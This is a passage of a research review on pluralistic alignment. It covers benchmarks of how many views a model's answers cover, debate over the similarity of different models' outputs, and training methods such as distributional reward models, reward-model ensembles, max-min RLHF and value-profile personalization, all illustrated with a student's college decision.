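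The percentages don't estimate how often displacement occurs in ordinary use, because Ariel and Laban wrote the scenarios themselves and checked that each one could cause displacement in at least one leading model. The scoring is more reliable than the choice of scenarios, since outside raters' displacement scores agreed well with Ariel and Laban's (0.82) on a sample of 191 replies.

A response can also pass this test without giving the student good advice. A detailed plan for attending the private college would remain after every supportive sentence was deleted, even if it never mentioned her family.

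### How many views one answer covers

Other research measures Overton pluralism, or how much of the range of reasonable views an answer covers. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions about politics, work, family and other subjects, then rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view. Participants also voted on statements others had written, and the researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with distinct views.

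An answer covers a view if the people who hold it give an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for one question is the share of views covered:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

Here W(x) is the set of reasonable views on question x, |W(x)| is the number of views, and the term in the sum is 1 if model M's answer covers view y and 0 otherwise. A second version of the measure weights each view by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered only the most common view (held by 61% of people) and a less common one (5%) would score 0.33 on the first measure and 0.66 on the second.

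| | Every view counts equally | Views weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that covers one view | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest view) |
| All eight models' answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The 0.17 in the table implies about six views per question, so a typical answer covered between two and three. DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall. The others, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all had lower weighted scores than an answer that satisfied only the largest group. Combining all eight models' answers still left almost a third of the views uncovered.

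These scores are probably quite noisy. About 60 people answered each question, so a group making up 5% of them had only about three members, and one person's rating could decide whether the group's view counted as covered. A perfect score may also be impossible, because people on opposite sides of a question might each feel that an answer that treats both sides fairly doesn't represent them.

A model can cover many views and still seem slanted. On the 15 questions also used in an earlier study of political slant, the models that covered more views tended to be the ones people had judged less neutral. The correlation was −0.41, but it is based on only seven models.

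Fine-tuning can also move variety from across a model's answers to within each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reexamined reports that models give less varied answers after fine-tuning. It found that the fine-tuned models wrote longer answers that each combined information from several of the base model's answers. A student who reads only one answer could benefit from this, even though a comparison of many answers would show a loss of diversity.

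### Do different models give the same answer?

If every chatbot overlooked the student's family, asking a second one would not reveal the omission. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. They had 25 models answer 100 such requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely pairs of lists matched, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

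Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They mainly object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two people who both write a metaphor about time will produce more similar texts than if one wrote about time and the other about oxygen, however original they are. The reanalysis therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Pairs of these answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

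Models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The two papers also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues wrote that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues classified 2,150 of the original answers and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, along with many rarer images. They also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested with newer models. Their count corrects the description of the clusters but doesn't make the models look more original.

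Neither paper measured how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) proposes making this comparison by estimating the range of human answers from a sample and checking which parts of it models reach.

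Changing the prompt reduced repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to choose something other models would not, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, many more answers became impossible to classify, and the researchers did not test the answers' quality.

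Jiang and colleagues also studied reward models, in work the reanalysis does not cover. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models. The scores matched less closely for answers that people disagreed about or rated about equally well. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since there is less to predict when answers have nearly the same average rating. The result still fits the earlier finding that reward models do not give nearly equal scores to answers that divide raters.

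Most of this work concerns creative writing and brainstorming, where variety is valuable in itself. With advice, it would not matter if all the leading chatbots explained the student's trade-off in nearly the same words, as long as they explained it correctly.

### Covering people's views and weighing one person's goals

An answer can become less useful to the person who asked as it covers more views. Suppose people fall into three groups based on whether they put career, family or cost first when choosing a college. The table shows how well each of the student's colleges serves the three goals and the weighted totals for two sets of priorities.

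| College | Career | Family | Cost | Total if family matters most (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | Total if career matters most (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, near home | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Private, far away | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

One answer gives each group's opinion a paragraph and stops there. All three groups feel represented, so it gets a perfect coverage score. Another answer notes that the student has put family first, recommends the public college and explains how this choice could hurt her career. People who put career first might not feel that it represents them, so its coverage could drop to two-thirds, even though it helps her decide and the first answer doesn't.

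The two skills overlap. A model that never brings up family as a reason to choose a college would fail both people who put family first and a student with several goals. But a model can include a reason and still misjudge how much it should count for that student.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief. The paper treats this as sycophancy, which is reasonable for a question about public affairs. But once the student states her priorities, the advice she gets should narrow somewhat. The harder task is to follow her priorities without hiding facts that might change her mind, such as the size of the debt.

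A better test for her kind of question would keep the facts the same and change only the student's priorities. With the numbers in the table, the recommendation should switch from the public to the private college when career becomes the top priority. A model that recommends the same college in both cases is not weighing the student's goals, even if its answer sounds balanced.

### What a direct test of the raters would need

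None of these studies varied the pool of raters, so they cannot show whether a narrow pool caused the weaknesses they found. Ali and colleagues varied the raters but did not measure the quality of advice. A direct test would vary the raters and measure the quality of advice on questions like the student's.

Researchers would vary only the pool of raters used in training. The narrow and wide pools would have the same number of people, and each person would judge the same number of answer pairs. Many pairs should contain answers that differ in which goals they cover and how they handle conflicts between goals.

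Comparing one narrow pool with one wide pool would not be enough, since any two groups of people differ somewhat by chance. Suppose that models trained on different pools of the same kind typically vary by 3 percentage points in how often they cover all of an asker's goals. With five pools of each kind, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. Researchers would probably detect a real effect of 5 points but could easily miss one of 2 points. Each model would also have to answer many questions. To reliably distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 answers for each kind of pool, even if the pools added no variation.

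A good adviser notices every goal, explains how the goals conflict, and follows the asker's priorities or asks about them. The test should score each model on these three skills separately.

People who face such a choice themselves should do at least some of the judging, and they should write down their priorities before reading the answers. If the judges came from the same pool as one group of raters, they might prefer the model that matches their tastes.

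A second pair of conditions would give both pools a checklist of the asker's goals. If the checklist improved the narrow pool's model as much as widening the pool did, developers could fix the problem by giving raters better instructions. If only widening the pool helped, the raters' backgrounds would matter in a way that instructions could not make up for.

Researchers could run a cheaper version using the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged. They could train two models on the same prompts, one on the choices of similar raters and the other on those of a mixed group. But those prompts have only about 26,000 judgments in total, which would leave about 13,000 for each model. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove a difference that came from the base model, so finding no effect with so little data would be weak evidence that who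 the raters are doesn't matter.

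## Methods that keep several preferences or goals in training

Widening the pool of raters does little good if training then merges all their choices into one score. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the differences. A reward model can give each answer a range of scores, or a developer can train several reward models whose scores differ roughly as people's judgments do. Both methods mostly preserve differences between people. A developer can also train the main model to cover several views in one answer, which puts those differences side by side, or give it a profile of the asker's own values, which is the only one of these methods that starts from what one person wants.

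### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues used distributional preference learning to detect the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's data. The method needs no more data than an ordinary reward model does: a prompt, two answers and a choice, with no record of who made it. For the version that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values, training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula

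$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_i \sum_j p(u_i \mid a)\, p(u_j \mid b)\, c_{ij}$$

Here p(u_i | a) is the probability that answer a is worth u_i, and c_ij is 1 if u_i is higher than u_j, 1/2 if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The spread represents disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it can stay wide no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

A range of scores doesn't determine which answer to reward. The researchers suggest judging each answer by the low end of its range, so that an answer that is terrible by one standard scores badly even if its average is high. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one. All the reward models in the table were trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together.

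| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using a range alone made the reward models rank harmful answers first more often. The benefit came from judging each answer by the low end of its range, here the value it would exceed 99% of the time.

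The same rule could help the student. If 80% of the people rating the four college answers have a career weight of 0.8 and the other 20% have a career weight of 0.2, the one-sided case for the private college is worth 0.82 to the career-minded raters and 0.28 to the others, an average of 0.71. The answer that explains the conflict is worth 0.70 to everyone. A reward model that uses the average would narrowly rank the one-sided answer first, while one that uses the low end would rank the answer that explains the conflict first.

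Caution has drawbacks, however. The thin list of pros and cons, worth 0.50 to everyone, would also outscore the one-sided answer. A few raters who hate any mention of financial aid could lower the score of every answer that includes it. The method's main weakness, as noted earlier, is that a wide range doesn't show whether raters disagree with one another or each feel torn. Reward models that score each attribute separately, such as ArmoRM, show more directly which goals conflict.

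### Several reward models in place of one

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each rater as a mixture of a few shared types, which they call prototypes. Their method borrows the ideal point model from psychology, in which every option is a point in space and a person prefers whichever option lies closer to her ideal. Rater i's ideal point a_i is a weighted average of the K prototypes p_k, and the distances determine her choices:

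$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = h\big(\lVert f(x,y_2) - f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x,y_1) - f(a_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

The weights w_ik are never negative and add up to 1. The function f maps answers and ideal points into a space where distance reflects human judgment, and h turns the difference in distance into a probability. Training fits f and the prototypes to everyone's choices, but fits a separate set of weights for each rater. To add a new person, a developer keeps everything else fixed and estimates only that person's weights from a few of their choices.

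Modeling raters as a mixture of types requires data that link each choice to a rater, with several choices per person. Chen and colleagues report that a small network trained this way on top of an existing language model was competitive with much larger reward models. They also found that rigid rating instructions had removed most of the differences between people in existing datasets. A mixture of types can't recover preferences that raters were told to ignore.

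An answer at an ideal point between two prototypes may not be what the student needs. If one prototype represents career and the other family, the answer halfway between them might explain how the goals conflict, or it might just give each goal a weak paragraph.

### Matching the share of raters on each side

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models without knowing who the raters are. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, then reward models carrying 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. Let α_j be the weight of reward model r_j, with all k weights adding up to 1. The share of the set that prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

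$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\{r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\}$$

where the last term is 1 if reward model j gives y₁ the higher score and 0 if it doesn't. With p* as the true share of raters who prefer y₁, the set is pairwise calibrated to within ε if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) - p^*(x,y_1,y_2))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

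The researchers build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares. They then calculate how far the set's prediction is from the vote share on each pair, train the next model to predict that error, and recalculate all the weights. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the career answer. A single model that favors this answer in effect predicts 100%, which is 25 points too high. Training on that error leads the next model to favor the family answer, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 then match the raters' split exactly.

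The method needs separate votes from several raters on each pair, which majority voting discards. Even four raters give only a rough estimate. If the population is evenly split, four randomly chosen people will all agree on one pair in eight.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight reward models on each of four datasets. With two to four models, the sets already matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model that always sides with one answer, and the gains leveled off at around six. Beating such a model is a weak test, since a single ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a probability for each pair, such as 75%. The clearer advantage of a set is that each reward model can train its own primary model, so one version can favor family without compromising on every answer.

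A developer could then show the student several answers, merge them into one, or let her pick the version that matches her priorities. Choosing a version at random according to the weights would keep the overall variety, but she might get career-minded advice one day and family-minded advice the next.

The main weakness is that the reward models may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different sets of models fit the same votes. Suppose raters split evenly between career and family on some pairs, and evenly between low cost and prestige on others. One set that fits these votes has a model that favors career and prestige and another that favors family and low cost. A second set that fits has a model that favors career and low cost and another that favors family and prestige. Only the first set includes a model that shares the priorities of the student, who wants low costs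 and a college near her family.

A calibrated set could also include a reward model with harmful preferences. The researchers measure how often each model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and prove that a developer can remove the most extreme models with a limited loss of calibration. But this measure shows only how unusual a model is, not whether it is harmful. A reward model that always favors putting family first might look extreme in a pool of raters who moved away for work.

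### Protecting the worst-off group

When different groups' reward models disagree, a developer who wants one primary model still needs a rule for combining them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

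Here r_u is the reward model for group u, and the rest is the usual training objective. The groups come from an algorithm called expectation–maximization. It repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best fits her choices, then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it. This requires a record of who made each choice, but no demographic information.

In one experiment, most of the simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The researchers also proved that using a single reward model must leave a gap between how well the resulting model serves a group and how well a model trained only for that group could serve it. Their lower bound on the gap is larger for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences. They report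 that their rule outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

In the financial aid example, the max-min rule leaves the majority, high-income students, worse off. They value the answer without aid information at 10, the balanced answer at 9 and the mostly-aid answer at 2, while low-income students value them at 0, 8 and 10. Ordinary training favored the answer without aid information. If there is no penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, the max-min rule gives the balanced answer eight times in nine and the mostly-aid answer once in nine. Both groups then get an average value of 8.2, so low-income students gain 8.2 points and high-income students lose 1.8 compared with ordinary training's favored answer.

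Always giving the balanced answer would have scored 9 points with high-income students and 8 with low-income ones. The max-min rule lowers the larger group's score by nearly 0.8 points to raise the smaller group's by 0.2, and it would do the same if low-income students were only 1% of users. It would also give just as much weight to a group with harmful preferences, unless the developer excluded that group.

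Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the max-min rule, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding five points to every score from low-income raters would fit their choices equally well, but it would change which group seems worst off. The rule would then give the balanced answer five times in nine and the answer without aid information four times in nine. An average across groups avoids this problem because the extra points raise every answer's average equally. They proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums such as averages avoid it. A developer could still give disadvantaged groups more weight in the sum, which Shirali and colleagues accept may be right in some cases.

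### Why an average requires information about raters

Training for the average value across groups, instead of protecting the worst-off group, has its own difficulty, because even unlimited comparisons can leave the average unclear, as the college example showed. Shirali and colleagues proved that this remains true when raters hesitate between close answers, unless the data contain information about the raters. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B exactly half the time. Perhaps 75% of them slightly prefer A and choose it 66% of the time, while 25% strongly prefer B and choose A only 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A leads by 0.66 points in the larger group and B leads by 3.9 points in the smaller one, so B is worth about half a point more on average. If the larger group slightly preferred B and the smaller one strongly preferred A by the same margins, the data would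 still show a 50–50 split, but A would have the higher average.

Linking two choices by the same rater provides some of the missing information. If everyone were indifferent, 25% of raters who judged the pair twice would choose A both times, compared with 33% in the divided pool. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much people differ on each pair, then correct direct preference optimization accordingly. The correction is only approximate, and it would not show which answer has the higher average here, because swapping the labels A and B leaves the 33% unchanged.

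With much richer data, the average can be learned exactly. Suppose one rater from each of several equally common groups judges every pair, and Δ_u is the lead of answer a over answer b in group u. If the raters all follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } a)}{P(\text{all prefer } b)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The sum in the exponent is the average lead multiplied by the number of groups, so a developer can learn the average from the pairs on which every group agreed. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's prompts with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimization, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model.

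This approach wastes a lot of data. If each group were equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, three groups would agree on one pair in four, and ten groups on one in 512. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three groups, any method of this direct kind that reliably finds the average must discard the pairs people disagree on. A developer who wants to use those pairs can train a reward model for each group, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the data, but this also requires knowing who belongs to which group.

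Most of these methods therefore conflict to some extent with raters' privacy. A random ID number is enough to link a person's choices without her name or income. But a long record of choices about religion, money and family could still reveal a good deal about her.

### Preferences or shortcuts

Keeping more information about raters helps only if reward models learn what people care about. Verhoeven and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing, as described earlier, the models' predictions for pairs in the training data with those for held-out pairs. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment.

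The reward models predicted the preferred answer in most new pairs, so they had learned something general. Part of what they learned was to score answers higher for being longer or for complying with the request. In PRISM, the pairs that the models could predict only after training on them often had short preferred answers, sometimes just one word. A rater might like a brief reply that tells the student to choose the public college if family comes first, but on a new question the reward model could still score a longer reply higher, even if that reply never reaches a recommendation.

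The models also used much of their capacity on easy cases. In both datasets, they benefited most from training on pairs where people strongly preferred one answer. The researchers think the Bradley–Terry formula encourages this. Widening a correct lead from two points to four cuts the training loss on a pair from 0.13 to 0.02, so training keeps rewarding a model for becoming more confident about answers it already ranks correctly. It would be more useful to improve the models on close calls, which include many judgments about conflicting goals.

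Flattery wasn't a major shortcut in these datasets. Features that measured flattery and agreement explained little of the models' performance, and the models did worse on new pairs where only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question.

These results come mainly from a model with 1 billion parameters, although a smaller test with a larger model led to the same conclusions. They are also correlations, and each pair was held out only five times. Verhoeven and colleagues tested ordinary single-score reward models, so their work doesn't show whether a set of reward models would do better. A set could do worse if splitting the data left less for each model to learn from. Because raters often disagree about length, a perfectly calibrated set might consist of one model that scores long answers higher and another that scores short ones higher. That would represent a real difference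 between people, but it wouldn't help the student weigh her goals.

### Training one answer to cover several views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward the primary model directly for covering more views. They start with ValuePrism, a dataset of 31,000 situations written by people. A language model wrote the dataset's 218,000 perspectives on these situations (values, rights and duties), and people reviewed them. After removing duplicates, they train the primary model on 16,000 example answers, then use reinforcement learning on about 12,000 situations. Each answer contains a list of perspectives and a readable summary.

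A program compares the perspectives listed in an answer with the reference perspectives for that situation. It pairs each perspective with at most one reference, so saying the same thing three ways earns credit only once. If an answer matches three of five references, its coverage is 60%. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition, and 0.2 for following the format. No rater judges the answers during this training, but the developer needs a good list of reference perspectives for every situation.

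The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training with GPT-5.4. The first column of results shows how strongly the answers express the reference views. The second shows an AI judge's scores on an adapted version of the coverage benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

| Model | Match with reference views (out of 100) | Benchmark coverage (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
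| Qwen3-8B after training, without that instruction | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Without the instruction, the untrained Qwen model scored only 21.0 on the first measure. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on the outside benchmark, which suggests the trained model partly learned the style of its training data. It still scored higher than the untrained model on both tests.

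When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding repetition in a test with a smaller model, the answers kept getting longer as the model padded its lists to raise coverage. With the reward in place, length leveled off. The rewards still do not penalize a distinct view that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity, the share of a model's views that people hold, alongside coverage. An answer with twelve views, three of which match the five references, would have 60% coverage but only 25% validity.

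The bigger weakness for the student is that an answer can earn full marks on any coverage score without helping her decide. A developer could replace the reference views with the asker's goals, and also reward answers for explaining where those goals conflict and what would settle the choice. Fu and colleagues did not test this. The added reward would probably need a careful human or AI judge, since sentence matching can't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

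### Advice based on the asker's own values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start with the values of the person asking for advice. They used a 57-item questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, that measures 19 values, including achievement, security and caring for others. A representative sample of 959 Americans filled it in, and the researchers picked 152 of the most varied profiles. Language models then wrote and checked 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. Such conflicts appeared in 25% of the requests for personal advice that the researchers found in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

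A person's whole profile contains much that is irrelevant to any one question. The method therefore calculates a priority for each value v:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Here u_v is how much more or less the person cares about the value than about her other values on average, and r_v is the value's relevance to the question, which a language model rates as 0, 0.5 or 1. The primary model receives the two values with the highest priorities and an instruction to give less weight to relevant values that matter less to her. In the strongest version, the researchers also trained a small add-on for each value, using direct preference optimization on pairs of answers that did and didn't express it.

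GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. In the table, fit is the correlation between the order of values in the answer and their order in the person's profile, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o scored the reasoning.

| What Llama-3.1-8B received | Fit to the person's values | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.131 | 4.00 |
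| Her age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Her full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The values that matter for this question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Those values, plus the trained add-ons | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which fits the earlier finding that people's backgrounds do little to predict their individual judgments. A demographic label can also make a model rely on stereotypes, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against mistaking a change in its answers for a better match to the group's preferences. Suppose 60% of students from some group would choose the nearby college, and a model recommends it 50% of the time without the label and 90% of the time with it. Adding the label changes the model's recommendation rate from 10 points too low to 30 points too high.

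The gains from value profiles are less impressive when people judge the answers. In a test with 51 participants, adding the selected values to the prompt raised their ratings of how strongly an answer expressed those values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. People were also less critical of the reasoning than GPT-4o was. They rated the reasoning of the strongest method 3.88 on average, compared with 4.10 for unpersonalized answers. Nobody tested whether the advice led to better decisions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how well answers matched the profile instead of asking people whether they liked the advice, because people might also judge other qualities.

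Some people benefited more than others. With the strongest method, fit ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value a person ranked highest, and it was generally lowest for people who put power, status or achievement first. The researchers suspect that the model's training toward caring and caution makes these values harder to express. Some resistance may be desirable if a person's priorities would lead her to harm others, but there is nothing wrong with a student caring most about her career.

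This approach comes closest to the student's problem, but it could still mishandle it because she has three goals and the method passes only two values to the model. If she cares slightly less about achievement than about her other values, the prompt may even include an instruction to play it down, although she asked about career prospects. General values also don't determine a particular choice, since someone can love her family and still want to live far away. Asking her how much each goal matters for this decision would be more precise and require less personal information than a 57-item questionnaire.

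A stored profile raises privacy concerns. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider it a basic requirement that people give informed consent and can withdraw it, whether a company collects profiles by questionnaire or infers them from conversations. They also warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, which would help anyone trying to manipulate that person. A milder danger is flattery. A model with a profile showing that the student puts family first might praise the public college and leave out how few employers recruit there.

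### Keeping to those values in a long conversation

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested single answers, but the student may discuss her choice for an hour. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ten-turn conversations between a chatbot and a second language model that played the user. They used three chatbots and ten scenarios about two conflicts: self-direction against security, and concern for others against power. They steered the chatbots toward one side of a conflict, either by giving them instructions or by altering their internal activity. The simulated user pushed toward the same side or the opposite one.

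The researchers trained a simple program to estimate from a chatbot's internal activity which values it was expressing. Without steering, all three chatbots leaned toward self-direction and concern for others. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, whichever matched the chatbot's own leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Steering may still have had an effect in those cases, because a chatbot that starts far to one side can move a long way and still end up on that side of the midpoint.

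A student worried about debt would presumably want the model to stress security, and would push it that way herself. Even then, instructions didn't reliably keep the two Llama models focused on security, and both drifted back toward self-direction over ten turns. Altering the models' internal activity caused less drift, but it sometimes made them repeat themselves endlessly. Steering Qwen3-14B toward security this way lowered its average coherence score from about 84 out of 100 to 25 or less.

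Liscio and colleagues did not check their measure of values against human judgment, and a real student might be more or less persuasive than a simulated one. The chatbots were also fairly small, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried using another language model to check for drift and remind the chatbot of its instructions. In the conflict between self-direction and security, this worked no better than giving the instructions once.
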